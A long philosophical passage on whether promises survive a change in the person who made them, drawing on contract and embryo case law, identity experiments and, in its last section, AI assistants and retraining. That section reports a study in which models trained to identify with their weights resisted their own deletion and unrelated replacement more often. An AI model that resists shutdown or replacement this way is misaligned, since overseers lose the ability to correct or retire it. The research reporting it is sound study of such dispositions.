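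Bankruptcy goes much further for people who owe money. In the simplest American procedure, a debtor gives up any property above a protected amount and is released from most of her unpaid debts. She still owes some, including child support, most student loans and money she obtained by fraud. Courts will not enforce a promise never to go bankrupt, so she cannot make a kind of Ulysses contract that gives up her later chance of a fresh start for a cheaper loan today. Bankruptcy could release Ana from her debt to Ben only if she were short of money, and it would do so even if she were still devout.

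No-fault divorce lets a spouse end a marriage by saying that it has broken down, without having to show money trouble or prove that either spouse has changed. Before California introduced it in 1970, a wife who wanted to leave generally had to prove that her husband had done something wrong, such as committing adultery. The law now ends the marriage whatever she may still owe him morally, then divides the property, sometimes with continuing support for the poorer spouse.

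Parfit suggested a justification based on personal identity for only one of these rules, the statute of limitations, which sets a deadline for going to court. The suggested reason was that an old offender is only weakly connected to his younger self. A similar argument would imply that Ana's creditors should lose their claims as her connection to the woman who borrowed weakens.

Farnsworth's principle of repose explains time limits on legal claims better than the idea that people change. Witnesses die, papers go missing, and at some point people need to be able to stop worrying about old claims. The details of the rules don't fit the idea that people change. In England a creditor usually has six years to sue over an ordinary contract, counted from when the debtor fails to pay, not from when she signs. If Ana stopped paying at 50, Ben would have until she was 56 to sue for the first missed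 payment, thirty-one years after her promise. A written acknowledgement of the debt restarts the six years, though writing a letter does not bring back her old character. Many countries also set no deadline for murder, though a murderer can change as much in forty years as a man who hit a policeman.

### Who decides about the frozen embryos

Courts have come closest to accepting a changed self in disputes between former couples about frozen embryos. Fertility clinics ask couples to sign forms stating what should happen to unused embryos if the couple separates, and one partner may later want something else.

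The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *A.Z. vs. B.Z.* (2000) concerned a husband and wife who signed seven of these forms between 1988 and 1991. On each one the wife wrote that, if they separated, the embryos should come back to her for implantation. The husband was there when she filled in the first form, and signed the others while they were still blank. The couple had twin daughters through the treatment in 1992. Three years later the wife had another embryo implanted without telling him, and he found out through a letter from their insurance company. She did not become pregnant. When they divorced, one vial of four embryos remained. She wanted to use them, and he asked the court to stop her.

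The trial judge sided with the husband because circumstances had changed. After the couple signed the last form, they had twins, the wife obtained a protective order against him, and he filed for divorce. The higher court agreed with the result but thought the form was meant to guide the clinic and was not a contract between the spouses. The form had no time limit, and it mentioned separation but not divorce. Because the husband had signed it blank, the judges also doubted that it recorded what he wanted.

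The judges also said they would not have enforced even a perfectly clear agreement if it made someone a parent against his will. They noted that Massachusetts no longer allowed lawsuits for breaking a promise to marry, and that a mother could not agree to an adoption before the birth. From these and similar rules they inferred that the law should not force people into family relationships they no longer want.

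The decision seems to be mainly about the freedom not to become a parent, though Matsumura reads it as a decision that the husband of 1991 could not bind the husband of 1995. The opinion refers to people who "subsequently reconsider their decisions", and someone can reconsider without becoming a different person. The judges also left open whether they would enforce an agreement to destroy embryos or donate them to research. That would be odd if they were worried about changed selves, because a man who agreed to destroy embryos can change as much as one who agreed to let his wife use them.

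Two years earlier, in *Kass v. Kass*, New York's highest court had been much more willing to enforce such agreements. The wife wanted to use the couple's embryos after the divorce, but their consent form gave them to the clinic for research. The court held that agreements of this kind should generally bind the couple, partly because they prevent misunderstandings and give clinics some certainty, and the embryos went to research. The New York and Massachusetts courts disagreed about how much an agreement counts, but in both cases the wife could not use the embryos, so the husband did not have to become a father against his will.

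Courts in New Jersey and Iowa gave more weight to changes of mind. In *J.B. v. M.B.* (2001), a former wife wanted seven embryos destroyed, while her former husband, for religious reasons, wanted them used or donated. The New Jersey Supreme Court said it would enforce agreements about embryos, but either party could change their mind until the embryos were used or destroyed.

In *In re Marriage of Witten* (2003), Tamera Witten wanted to use embryos that she and her husband Trip had stored under a form requiring both signatures for their release. The Iowa Supreme Court accepted that the form was otherwise valid, but held that neither spouse could enforce it against the other after a change of mind. The embryos were to stay frozen until the two agreed. The court relied on the legal scholar Carl Coleman, who thinks people are entitled to make these decisions according to their "contemporaneous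 wishes, values, and beliefs". Coleman has also written that an old decision about embryos can seem to have been made by a "completely different person".

A Pennsylvania case, *Zummo v. Zummo* (1990), is closer to Ana's. A couple had agreed before their wedding to raise their children as Jews. The court refused to enforce the agreement, saying that enforcement would infringe the constitutional freedom "to question, to doubt, and to change one's convictions". That principle protects what a parent teaches her children, but it would not obviously cover a debt for half a house, even if the money went to a religious school.

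Some judges have since enforced embryo agreements over a later objection. In *Bilbao v. Goodwin* (2019), a couple had chosen on a clinic's form to have their embryos discarded if they divorced. When they did, the husband wanted the embryos preserved, but the Connecticut Supreme Court enforced the form. That ruling did not make anyone a parent. An Illinois appeals court had gone further in 2015, when it let a woman use embryos against the wishes of her former boyfriend, who had agreed to help create them before cancer treatment damaged her fertility. Since 2018, Arizona law has required divorce courts to give embryos to the spouse who intends to bring them to birth, whatever the couple agreed, and it normally relieves the other spouse of parental duties.

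### Whether a changed self is a good reason

Matsumura calls the argument in these cases the "different selves rationale" and thinks it fails even on its own terms. One objection is that it gives no reason to prefer the later self, since having a child mattered as much to the husband in *A.Z.* when he signed as when he objected. He could also change his mind again after the judgment. Norma McCorvey, the "Roe" of *Roe v. Wade*, supported abortion rights for years, then converted and asked a federal court to reopen her own case. In *J.B.*, the New Jersey court protected one change of mind by allowing the embryos to be destroyed, so a later change of mind could have no effect.

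This is convincing as far as identity goes, but there is another reason to listen to the person in court, which is that he will have to live with the result. The husband who signed in 1991 would meet the child only as the man he was in 1995 and after. The same reason applies to everyone held to a promise, including Ana each time a payment is due, so it has to be combined with some idea of which results are too much to impose. Matsumura's point about later changes is strongest when a judgment destroys the embryos, and weaker against the Iowa rule, which keeps them frozen in case the couple agree. But Tamera was 36 and had a history of fertility problems, so waiting for Trip to change his mind could easily mean never using them.

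Matsumura argues that the rationale is also hard to confine to family matters. Courts do not protect people from regretting sterilisation, which is often permanent. People can also sign away constitutional rights in advance, for example by agreeing to settle disputes through private arbitration instead of a jury trial. One review of studies found that people regret choices about education and careers more often than choices about romance and family. So if change justifies release, a lawyer who has come to hate the law should have as good a claim to it as a reluctant father.

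Courts could accept this and still treat parenthood differently because of what enforcement would make someone do. They will not order Wagner to sing, and they need not order Trip to become a father, whether or not either has changed. But this defence gives up the different selves rationale. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *T.F. vs. B.L.* (2004) shows how far the defence can extend. A woman had promised her partner that she would act as a parent to a child the partner conceived with donor sperm. The court found that they had an agreement but refused to enforce it because "parenthood by contract" was not the law of Massachusetts. The child already existed, so the ruling protected the promisor's freedom over the interests of a mother who had conceived because of the promise.

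Matsumura also argues that a narrative account of identity favours enforcement, because people normally fit even a religious conversion into one life story. One participant in a psychological study said that becoming a Christian had made them a different person from five years before, but then described the change as an improvement in their own life. This is good evidence against Kronman's fear that an old decision will remain foreign to someone's life. It does not show that a court should enforce the decision, because a person who stops paying can have as coherent a life story as one who continues.

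A narrower version of Kronman's argument is still sound without the idea of two selves. Being forced to act every day for a cause one has rejected is worse than paying damages for breaking the promise, and Kronman would still let the promisee recover damages. Matsumura accepts that courts may refuse to enforce intimate agreements for other reasons, including unfair terms, changed circumstances and the difficulty of ordering someone to carry them out. Together, these reasons would allow most of what the courts in the embryo cases wanted to do.

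### What is left to pay

The table sets out what each release answers to and what the promisor still owes.

| Release | What it answers to | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Damages instead of performance | Any change of mind | Compensation for the promisee's loss |
| Impracticability and frustration | A changed world | No damages, though money may have to go back |
| No orders to perform personal services | A protected freedom | Damages for leaving |
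| Ban on peonage | A protected freedom | The debt, or damages |
| California's seven-year limit | A protected freedom | Nothing for later years, except under some recording contracts |
| Cooling-off periods | Pressure or haste at signing | Nothing, once goods and money go back |
| Bankruptcy | Lack of money, and the freedom to start again | Only the debts that the law exempts |
| No-fault divorce | A protected freedom | A division of property, sometimes support |
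| Statutes of limitations | The passage of time | In England, a debt the creditor can no longer sue for |
| Refusal to enforce embryo agreements | A protected freedom; in some opinions, a changed person | Usually nothing for the disappointed partner |

When courts release someone from a promise, they usually still require compensation if money can make up for most of the loss and paying it leaves the promisor free. Bankruptcy has to cancel debts because they are what the person needs release from. The lack of compensation is harder to justify in the embryo cases. The Iowa court could have ordered Trip to pay for Tamera's fertility treatment and still left him free not to become a father, and the legal scholar Nancy Kim has argued that it should have recognised a claim for what Tamera had done in reliance on him. But no sum could have replaced embryos made when she was younger, and a large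 enough bill might have pushed Trip into agreeing to their use.

None of these rules releases Ana from the house contract merely because she has lost her faith. She has had Ben's half of the house for twenty-five years, and her obligation is to pay money.

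## Experiments on what people think a changed person still owes

Courts take little interest in how much Ana has changed. Philosophers who are interested in such changes often rely on claims about what ordinary people would say. Parfit, for example, appeals to what "most people" believe about distant cousins and about who can release someone from a promise. Psychologists have tested some related beliefs, mostly by asking Americans online about imaginary patients.

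### Which changes make someone "a different person"

Strohminger and Nichols (2014), in *The essential moral self*, gave 148 Americans a story about Jim, who has a partial brain transplant after an accident. In different versions he wakes up unchanged, unable to recognise objects, without memories of his own life, without desires, or without a moral conscience. Each participant read one version and rated the statement "The transplant recipient is still Jim" from 1 (complete agreement) to 7 (complete disagreement). The average rating was 2.3 when nothing had changed, 2.7 when he could not recognise objects, 3.7 when he had lost his memories or his desires, and 4.8 when he had lost his conscience. The average participant leaned towards saying that he was no longer Jim only in the version where he had lost his conscience.

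In a second study, 209 people imagined pills that each permanently removed one of 62 traits, and rated how much each pill would change the person who took it, from 0 to 100 per cent. Moral traits averaged 61, personality traits 52, desires and preferences 40, memories 39 and perception 38. Losing religious piety, which independent raters had classed as a moral trait, scored 52, and losing shyness scored 57. By this measure, losing her faith changed Ana more than losing a typical memory would have, but slightly less than losing her shyness would change a shy woman.

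These results fit Parfit's view that amnesia would be better than acquiring an obnoxious character, and they suggest that ordinary people don't count all psychological links equally. But a change of religion may matter less to people than the average for moral traits suggests. Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young (2017) found that people gave more weight to changes in memories and widely shared moral beliefs than to changes in preferences and controversial moral beliefs. So a sister who began to approve of cruelty would probably seem more changed than one who stopped going to services.

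People may also judge their own continuity differently from other people's. *Identity, Personal Continuity, and Psychological Connectedness across Time and over Transformation*, by Urminsky and Bartels, reviews work in which a change disturbed people's sense of their own continuity more if they thought the changed feature had caused many of their other features. No single kind of change was consistently the most disruptive. This suggests that Ana's links to her younger self could be weighted by how much else in her life she thinks each one shaped. However, the weights would then depend on Ana's beliefs about herself, which Ben cannot check.

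The direction of a change also matters. The philosopher Kevin Tobia, whose work is the subject of The Brains Blog's *Neuroethics Symposium on Tobia’s “Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics”*, argues that people see changes for the better as preserving identity more than changes for the worse. According to Urminsky and Bartels, such judgements depend on the moral beliefs of the person judging. Ben, who still believes, would then be more likely than his sister Ana to say that she has become someone else. If a promise weakened as its maker became a different person, Ana would have a better excuse for breaking hers on Ben's view than on her own.

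Most of this work concerns imaginary people, but in 2015 Strohminger and Nichols studied the relatives of people with dementia. The relatives saw a greater loss of identity when the illness had affected moral behaviour than when it had mainly affected memory or other abilities.

### Two meanings of "not the same person"

In 2018 the psychologists Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom objected that participants who say Jim is no longer Jim may mean only that his character has changed. In their view, the studies were meant to measure numerical identity but measured similarity. They argued that nobody would conclude that Jim's debts were cancelled or that he needed a new passport.

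Lithuanian has separate phrases for two meanings of "the same". *Tas pats* means one and the same thing, and *toks pats* means something exactly alike. When Renatas Berniūnas and Vilius Dranseika asked Lithuanian speakers about a man who had lost his memories, distinguishing the two phrases made participants more willing to say that he was the same person. Researchers can also find out which meaning people have in mind by asking whether a changed person still owes old debts.

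### Debts after a head injury and after a brain swap

Protzko, Tobia and colleagues (2023), in *Do Obligations Follow the Mind or Body?*, told 289 Americans about a woman who took out a $10,000 loan and got a speeding ticket on the way home. Later a piece of construction equipment fell on her head, and surgeons replaced the damaged brain tissue. In one version she had only forgotten how to swim. In the other she had lost her moral conscience, and participants saw her as much more of a different person. Across the two versions, 87 per cent said she had to repay the loan and 92 per cent said she had to pay the ticket. Losing her conscience made no detectable difference to these answers.

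This is good evidence that people who call someone a different person do not usually mean that her debts have disappeared. It is weaker evidence about Ana's promise to Ben, because J— had presumably received the bank's money, whereas in the original story Ben gave Ana nothing. Participants may also have taken "have to pay" as a question about the law. They could answer only yes or no, so someone who thought J—'s debt had weakened but not disappeared, in line with Parfit's scaling argument, would still have answered yes.

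The next study separated mind from body. Its 300 participants read about Jane, who owed $2,000 on a bank loan, a tax fine or a promise to a charity, depending on the version. After a car crash, surgeons swapped her brain with Anne's. Participants decided how much the bank should take from each woman's account. Of the 257 who took something, 50 per cent took it all from Jane's old account, which the researchers counted as the obligation following her body. Another 21 per cent took it all from Anne's, which counted as the obligation following Jane's mind, and the rest split it. The answers did not differ detectably between the loan, the fine and the promise.

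The bank accounts complicate this result. A participant who thought Jane had woken up in Anne's body might have taken the money from Jane's old account because it was still Jane's money. The researchers would have counted that participant as following the body.

A larger study avoided this problem for at least one of its questions. The researchers surveyed 1,500 people, chosen to resemble the American adult population, and asked them to divide a prison sentence between "John's body with Adam's brain in it" and "Adam's body with John's brain in it". Among those who understood that memories move with the brain, 41 per cent gave the whole sentence to the man with John's brain and 11 per cent gave it to the man with John's body. For a fine, the figures were 35 and 26 per cent. Many of the others split the punishment between the two men.

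So Locke's view that responsibility goes with consciousness is not plain common sense. In a further survey of 1,500 people, those who said the fine should follow the body were more likely to believe in hidden essences, for example that a heart transplant from a violent criminal could make the recipient a little more violent.

Protzko and colleagues also compared 679 members of the public with 576 lawyers, accountants and bank managers whose work involves tracking obligations. The professionals were more likely to say that a fine and an employment contract follow the body. The researchers suggest that a body is easier to identify when someone has to enforce a debt. This resembles the argument that Ben may rely on the sister he can see without keeping track of her inner development. Some answers may therefore reflect whom a bank could pursue in practice rather than who owes the money.

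These cases do not settle Ana's case, because she still has both the brain and the body she had at 25. People who think obligations follow the mind and people who think they follow the body would both say she is still bound, unless they thought a change of values could replace one mind with another. J—'s case is closer to that question, and nearly everyone thought J—'s debts remained.

### What people think they owe someone who has changed

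A promisee can change too. In *The Moral Self and Moral Duties* (Everett, Skorburg and Savulescu, 2020), participants chose someone close to them and imagined that a kidnapper had swapped that person's brain with a stranger's. The loved one's mind then stayed the same, lost all its memories, or lost its moral conscience. Both patients later needed an injection, but there was only enough for one.

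In the first study, with 290 participants, most people saved the patient with their loved one's brain. But 23 per cent saved neither patient when both had lost their consciences, compared with 5 per cent when they had lost their memories and 7 per cent when nothing mental had changed. In the second study, 288 people decided whether to give up work and care for one of the patients at home. They felt less obliged to care for a loved one whose mind had changed, but whether the patient had lost memory or conscience made no clear difference. The study also did not replicate the finding that losing one's conscience disturbs identity more than losing one's memory, and Everett and colleagues could not explain why.

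Everett and colleagues take the link between identity and duty as evidence that participants were not thinking only about similarity. The link could also arise because the patient without a conscience felt nothing when the kidnapper threatened to torture people he used to love. Someone might let the patient die because he had become frightening, even while being sure he was the same person.

The results give some support to the feelings of the Russian's wife in Parfit's story. They don't show that people would think her promise to the young man still bound her, because nobody in these studies had made a promise to the earlier person.

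### Choosing between an earlier wish and a later one

Toomey, Lewis and colleagues, in *Advance Medical Decision-Making Differs Across First- and Third-Person Perspectives*, tested a case much like Margo's on 1,445 Americans aged 18 to 51. Participants considered whether they, their best friend or a stranger called Robin should have treatment for a fatal but curable illness after serious cognitive decline. They gave their own view for themselves and for the friend, while the story gave Robin's view. They then watched a thirty-second nature film, meant to suggest the passing of time, and read that the person was now in their seventies, had Alzheimer's disease and wanted the opposite. The story described patients who now wanted treatment as generally happy and those who now refused it as generally depressed.

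| Patient | Followed a new wish for treatment | Followed a new refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Stranger | 78% | 64% |
| Best friend | 77% | 63% |
| Oneself | 59% | 54% |

Most participants sided with the patient's current wish. On this evidence, common sense does not support Dworkin's view that the earlier competent decision should prevail. His view got more support when people were deciding for themselves, but those participants had just stated a preference of their own and may have wanted to be consistent. They also had no experience of the illness and were given half a minute to imagine their lives several decades ahead.

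Participants also said whether the patient was still their "true self" deep down, and not just the same person in a superficial sense. Between half and three quarters of each group said yes, though people said it less often about themselves than about a stranger. In most conditions, those who said yes were more likely to follow the patient's current wish. Toomey and colleagues report that a 2023 study by Brian Earp and colleagues found the same link among people deciding for someone else.

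Many participants apparently reasoned that if Margo is still herself, others should listen to her now, and that if she is not, they should do what the real Margo wanted. Some respondents in the Bipolar UK survey reasoned the same way about their own episodes of illness. This is nearly the reverse of the identity objection to advance directives. People who say that someone is "not herself" may be giving a reason to enforce her earlier decision, whereas Parfit treats weak connectedness as a reason to relax it.

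### Leaving the costs to a later self

Ana made her promise at 25, but the payments she would most resent come after her loss of faith. Some experiments suggest that people readily place costs after such a change. *Psychological Connectedness and Intertemporal Choice* (Bartels and Rips, 2010) reports experiments in which participants read about characters who went through life-changing events, such as a religious conversion, and decided when each character should receive benefits and bear costs. Participants preferred the benefits to come before the change and the costs after it. The events happened at different times for different characters, so this was not simply a preference for getting good things early.

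In a 2011 experiment that Urminsky and Bartels describe, researchers told some college students about to graduate that graduation would greatly change their identity, and others that their identity would stay stable. The students then chose between lottery prizes, a $120 gift certificate in a week or one worth up to $240 in a year. Those told to expect a large change were more likely to take the earlier prize. An earlier study by Shane Frederick had found almost no correlation between how similar people felt to their future selves and how much they discounted future money. Later studies, including some with real prizes, have mostly found a link between the two.

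These findings support Parfit's claim about self-concern as a description of how people behave, but they are little help in deciding whether a later self must keep an earlier self's promise. If people of 25 tend to discount the burdens on their later selves, some of them promise too much, and Ben might count that in Ana's favour when she asks him to release her. But it would not cancel the promise, just as shortsighted spending does not cancel a credit-card debt.

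### Promises after a change of values

No published experiment appears to have asked people directly whether a promise still binds someone whose values have changed. The closest is the charity version of Jane's brain swap, in which her values did not change. Economists have studied promises in the laboratory, but to answer other questions. In Ederer and Stremitzer's *Moral Intuitions of Promise Keeping* (2018), 107 students played a game for money after telling each other whether they promised to share. In the main experiment, players who had promised kept their word 49 per cent of the time if their partner had also promised, and 21 per cent if the partner had refused to. The players had no time to change their values between promising and choosing.

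A useful study would describe a woman's promise to her brother and vary whether she later reasons her way out of her faith, loses it through brainwashing, or keeps it and simply wants the money. Participants would rate the strength of her obligation on a scale, to detect a partial weakening. They would also judge whether she would owe her brother an apology or compensation if she stopped keeping the promise, which would help to distinguish a lapsed promise from an overridden one.

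How much the answers would matter depends on why promises bind. If Ana created the obligation by using a normative power, as Raz and Owens think, a large majority could be wrong about whether it survives, as it could about any other moral question. Opinion matters more if promising is a social practice, as Rawls thinks, because what people accept as an excuse is evidence of the practice's rules, though the rules would still have to be fair. It also matters more if the obligation comes from the expectation Ana raised, as Scanlon thinks, because it then depends on what Ben could reasonably expect. If everyone in their town had assumed that a lifelong promise to a religious school ends when the promisor loses their faith, Ben would have had little reason at 25 to count on the money after Ana lost hers.

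## What the promisor is when an AI system makes a promise, and what retraining changes

However much Ana changed, it was clear which human being had made the promise to Ben, but it is much less clear who or what makes a promise when the words come from an AI system. Suppose Ben does the school's accounts with the help of an AI assistant, a chatbot built on a large language model. In March he is thinking of borrowing again, and a reply on his screen reads, "I promise to warn you whenever a loan looks too risky." In June the company that runs the assistant trains the model further to make it more encouraging, and the warnings become rare.

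### Whether "I promise" makes a promise

Some philosophers would say that the assistant promised Ben nothing, because it cannot take responsibility for its words. Löhr's *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* quotes Philip Nickel, who calls it "absurd" to hold a computer system accountable for a promise. It also quotes Butlin and Viebahn, who argue that penalties for false statements work only on speakers for whom losing credibility is bad, and that chatbots have no interests to damage. The argument extends easily to the loss of trust that Hume saw as the penalty for breaking a promise. If Ben stops trusting the assistant, the company may lose a customer, but the assistant loses nothing.

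On a common view, people or a company make the promise, using the chatbot only as a proxy. Green and Michel think that such systems speak on behalf of the engineers who designed them, and that corporations may also be responsible. In Ben's case the company is the better candidate for the promisor, since the engineers never dealt with him and may have left by June.

Löhr accepts the proxy view for simple purchases. If someone orders chocolate through Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, and gets socks, Amazon owes the apology. He thinks the view fails for more sophisticated chatbots that keep learning from their users. In his example, a future Alexa "promises" to buy a new product for its owner as soon as it goes on sale, but doesn't. Amazon finds no fault in the program, cannot explain the failure, and points out that the device is still learning, as the manual said it would be. Löhr concludes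 that someone owes the customer an answer, but neither Amazon nor its engineers do. He therefore thinks that either chatbots do not really speak, and people have no words for what they do, or the notion of responsibility has to become broad enough to include them. He prefers to broaden it.

The example does not quite establish the gap. A shop is responsible for what its staff promise customers, even though it can't predict everything they say. The warning in the manual looks like a limit on what Amazon promised, not a reason to think that Alexa made a promise instead. People also have words for sentences that have no speaker. When a station display shows a train that never comes, passengers complain to the railway. Löhr could answer that nobody argues with a display, whereas Ben can ask the assistant for its reasons, challenge them and get an apology. That difference is real, but it shows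 only that the exchange has the form of a commitment, not that the assistant can be held to one.

His argument is even weaker when applied to retraining. The future Alexa changes in its owner's home, outside anyone's control, whereas the company decided to retrain Ben's assistant and chose what to train it towards. If the company is the promisor, the promisor is the same in June as it was in March, and it did the retraining itself, much as a shop might tell its staff to stop honouring a guarantee.

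### What Ben might be dealing with

Anyone who wants to hold the AI system itself responsible has to say which thing that is. A language model consists of weights, which are numbers that training sets. The company runs copies of the weights on many machines. Each time Ben sends a message, one or more of these machines process the conversation so far and generate the next reply. The "I" in the reply could refer to several things, and retraining does not affect them all in the same way.

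If the promisor is the weights, even slight retraining ends the promisor's existence, because it changes the numbers. Ferrario (2025), in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, discusses a similar rule, that an artefact remains the same only while its physical make-up does, and calls it too strict to be useful. The weights are also an odd party to a promise, because the same numbers generate replies to everyone who uses the assistant and contain no record of Ben.

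The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that users of language models talk to a virtual entity tied to a single conversation thread and its memory. He calls this entity a "quasi-agent" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, terms that leave open whether its beliefs and desires are real. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) objects that by this standard ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, quasi-desired to know more about its users, and that philosophers will eventually have to decide whether the beliefs are real.

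Another philosopher, Jonathan Birch, thinks the lasting partner in a conversation is an illusion, since different machines in Vancouver, Virginia and Texas may process successive replies. *Are LLMs Persisting Interlocutors* defends Chalmers by comparing the thread to an online shopping cart, which is real and holds someone's shopping even though it also runs on many machines. A thread could presumably survive retraining if Ben continued the March conversation in June. It would then be in much the same position as Ana, with a perfect record of the promise but different dispositions. If he opened a new chat instead, he would be dealing with something that had never promised him anything.

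Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, argue that the character in a chat, the person-like figure that the model and the user sustain between them, may have beliefs and intentions. They compare a chat to a game of Dungeons & Dragons in which Roberta plays a queen and Callum a bard. The queen and the bard don't have minds, because the two players' minds are enough to explain the game. They argue that a chat has no similar explanation that makes the character's mind unnecessary. If we can predict the conversation efficiently only by attributing beliefs and intentions to the character, then on one plausible theory of mind it has them. Since the character exists in the conversation and not inside any one model, it can continue while several models take turns.

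They make this claim about a single conversation, so it doesn't directly cover an assistant's persona across thousands of chats. An earlier step in their argument also suggests caution about retraining. They grant that a doctor who takes over a patient and reads the notes is not continuous with the previous doctor. They say she would be if she were an exact duplicate, and they leave open whether a close resemblance would be enough. A retrained model that processes Ben's old transcript has the equivalent of the notes, but it is no longer a duplicate of the earlier model. It is also awkward that Ben helps to sustain the promisor, since a promise is supposed to bind someone other than the person who receives it.

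Ferrario starts from the fact that AI systems need retraining to stay useful, and asks when they persist through it. On his account, a system is the same at two times if three things match:

- its function, such as predicting credit risk from financial data;
- its trustworthiness profile, the list of commitments it must meet, such as accuracy above 90 per cent;
- its trustworthiness level, which measures how well it meets them.

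A single level can cover a range of accuracy. In Ferrario's toy example, the level is 1 for accuracy of at least 90 per cent, 0.5 from 70 up to 90 per cent, and 0 below that, so a system that slips from 94 to 91 per cent is still the same system. The outcome is less clear when accuracy falls further and engineers later repair it. The formal test compares the levels only at the two times, so a system that has fully recovered should count as the same one. But Ferrario says a fitness app did not persist when a bug lowered its level and engineers restored that level with a new model.

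Ferrario is not writing about promises, and his account has odd results when applied to them. Suppose the assistant's profile includes warning users about risky loans. It could miss a few warnings and stay within its range. If it stopped warning Ben altogether, it would no longer be the system that made the promise, and he would have nobody to complain to. If the profile doesn't include the warnings, retraining could remove them all and the system that made the promise would still exist. Whether Ben has a promisor to complain to would therefore depend on what the company wrote in a specification he has probably never seen.

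The promisor might also be the model family, the whole line of versions and successors, which persists through almost any change. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Identity Is More Than Recall*, tested AI agents on 31 August 2026 and first used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to mark the answers. By 5 September they had re-marked all the answers with GPT-6 Astra, which they adopted as their main judge. Suppose Sol's output had included a promise to mark all their later tests by the same standard. If the two models belong to one family, as their names suggest, the family would still be bound by that promise after Astra took over. But the doubt about whether children inherit their parents' commitments applies to successor models too.

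The table shows whether Ben would still be dealing with the March promisor after three different events.

| Candidate | Ben opens a new chat | The company trains the model further | A new model takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weights | Yes | No | No |
| Conversation thread | No | Probably, if he continues the old chat | Probably, if he continues the old chat |
| Character | Unclear | Possibly, if he continues the old chat | Possibly, if he continues the old chat |
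| Function and trustworthiness | Yes | If function, profile and level match | If function, profile and level match |
| Model family | Yes | Yes | If it belongs to the family |

### Training a model to identify with one candidate

Ben could ask the assistant what its "I" refers to, but the answer would depend on its training. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained copies of each of five openly available models, teaching each copy to describe itself in one of five ways: as its weights, the process now running, its model family, its goal, or its preferences. For the model family, they cite *The Artificial Self* (2026) by Raymond Douglas and colleagues, which sets out different boundaries an AI's identity might have. Each copy learned from 1,200 short questions and answers about identity. Hao and Ho removed anything that expressed a wish, an intention or a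 value judgement.

They then gave the trained models imaginary proposals to end one of the five things and compared their answers with the original models'. Copies trained to identify with their weights rejected the deletion of those weights 45 percentage points more often than the originals did. The corresponding increase was 52 points for the running process, 27 for the family, 24 for preferences and 8 for the goal. In 14 of 20 comparisons, the trained models rejected the loss of the other things less often than the originals did, so they had not become more resistant to change in general.

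The training also affected how the models responded to being replaced. When a proposal would shut a model down and give its work to an identical copy, the weights-trained models approved 74 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for the original models. When the replacement was unrelated, the weights-trained models approved 18 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for the original models.

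These are choices between options in invented scenarios, and Hao and Ho trained each version only once, so the results may not predict what a working system would do. Still, a short course of training only about identity changed answers to questions the training never covered. So a company that retrained the assistant's tone might unintentionally alter its other dispositions. The assistant's own account of what it is also can't settle who promised Ben, because the company could train in a different account by the summer.

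### What retraining does to memory, dispositions and stated values

The promise to Ben still exists as text after retraining. A company normally stores transcripts and saved notes separately from the weights, so retraining doesn't change them, and in June the model can still process the whole March conversation. The model's general knowledge is in the weights, where further training can damage it. Its dispositions, such as how readily it generates a warning, are mostly there too, and the company retrained the model to change those dispositions.

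A system's stated values can come both from training and from a written description of its character, which many systems load at the start of each conversation. Someone can rewrite this description in a minute and compare the old and new versions line by line. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, contrasts such edits with retraining, writing that "a change to weights alters the interpreter of the instruction". The June model might therefore have the same written description as the March one, including a line about being frank with users, yet treat far fewer loans as calling for frankness.

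Tallam tested whether restoring an agent's description also restores its behaviour. The agent ran on GPT-4.1 mini, and its original description told it to be careful and open about uncertainty. Tallam replaced this with one that told it to be decisive and keep caveats short. The agent then received a series of messages from users who wanted speed, which it could save to memory. Tallam then put the original description back but kept the memories. A second model, GPT-4.1, scored the agent's answers to five tasks, such as whether to approve a suspicious payment. One score, from 1 to 7, measured how strongly an answer showed the brisk style.

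| Condition | Brisk style | Match with current description |
|---|---|---|
| Original description, no memories | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited description, no memories | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited description, with memories | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Original description restored, memories kept | 5.4 | 3.6 |

The edit had raised the brisk score by 5 points, and 3.4 of them (68 per cent) remained after the original description returned. Tallam calls the experiment preliminary. It used one model and five tasks, and it never altered any weights. It also had no control agent that kept its original description throughout and received the same messages. Those messages asked for speed, and one began "please remember", so the agent may have stayed brisk simply because its notes recorded that its users wanted this. The temporary change of description may have mattered little. Even so, the experiment suggests that a company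 may not be able to undo a change just by restoring the old description. If it brings back the March description but keeps the notes from a summer of cheerful lending advice, Ben may not get his warnings back.

### Measuring how much is left

If the company has kept the March weights, it can ask the March and June versions of the assistant the same questions at the same time, which nobody can do with Ana at 25 and Ana at 50. Suppose it gives both versions 100 risky loan applications, and the March version warns about 90 and the June version about 36 (these figures are invented). By this measure, the June version has kept 40 per cent of the March version's disposition to warn. Yet if both versions are given the transcript and asked what the assistant promised, both may answer correctly every time.

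Zhao and Zhao found a similar gap between what agents can recall and what they bring up unprompted. They gave agents invented identities, each with a name, a mission and a "parent" agent it came from. Asked directly, the agents named the parent in all 48 answers. Asked to describe themselves in four sentences, including where they came from, they named it in 1 of 48. The wording of the question explains part of this gap. In a follow-up with eight identities, none of the self-descriptions included all three of the name, the parent and the usual form of address for a collaborator, but seven did once the question listed each explicitly. The benchmark also tests whether an agent's choices follow the values it was given, which is closer to what Ben needs.

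Perrier and Bennett (2026), in *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, propose two scores calculated from records of an agent's actions. The scores distinguish commitments that each appear somewhere within a stretch of activity from commitments that are all active at a single step. For example, an assistant might have Ben's promise in its notes on Monday and process his loan application on Tuesday without ever using both in the same step.

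Such tests could only partly replace the guesses about connectedness that any scaling rule needs. Zhao and Zhao compared agents that were set up separately, rather than following one agent through a change. The scores also depend on the marker, since Claude Opus 5 marked the same answers an average of 12.5 points lower than GPT-6 Astra did. And the scores do not show how to weigh the 40 per cent against the perfect recall, the same difficulty that arose with Ana's lost faith and remembered promise.

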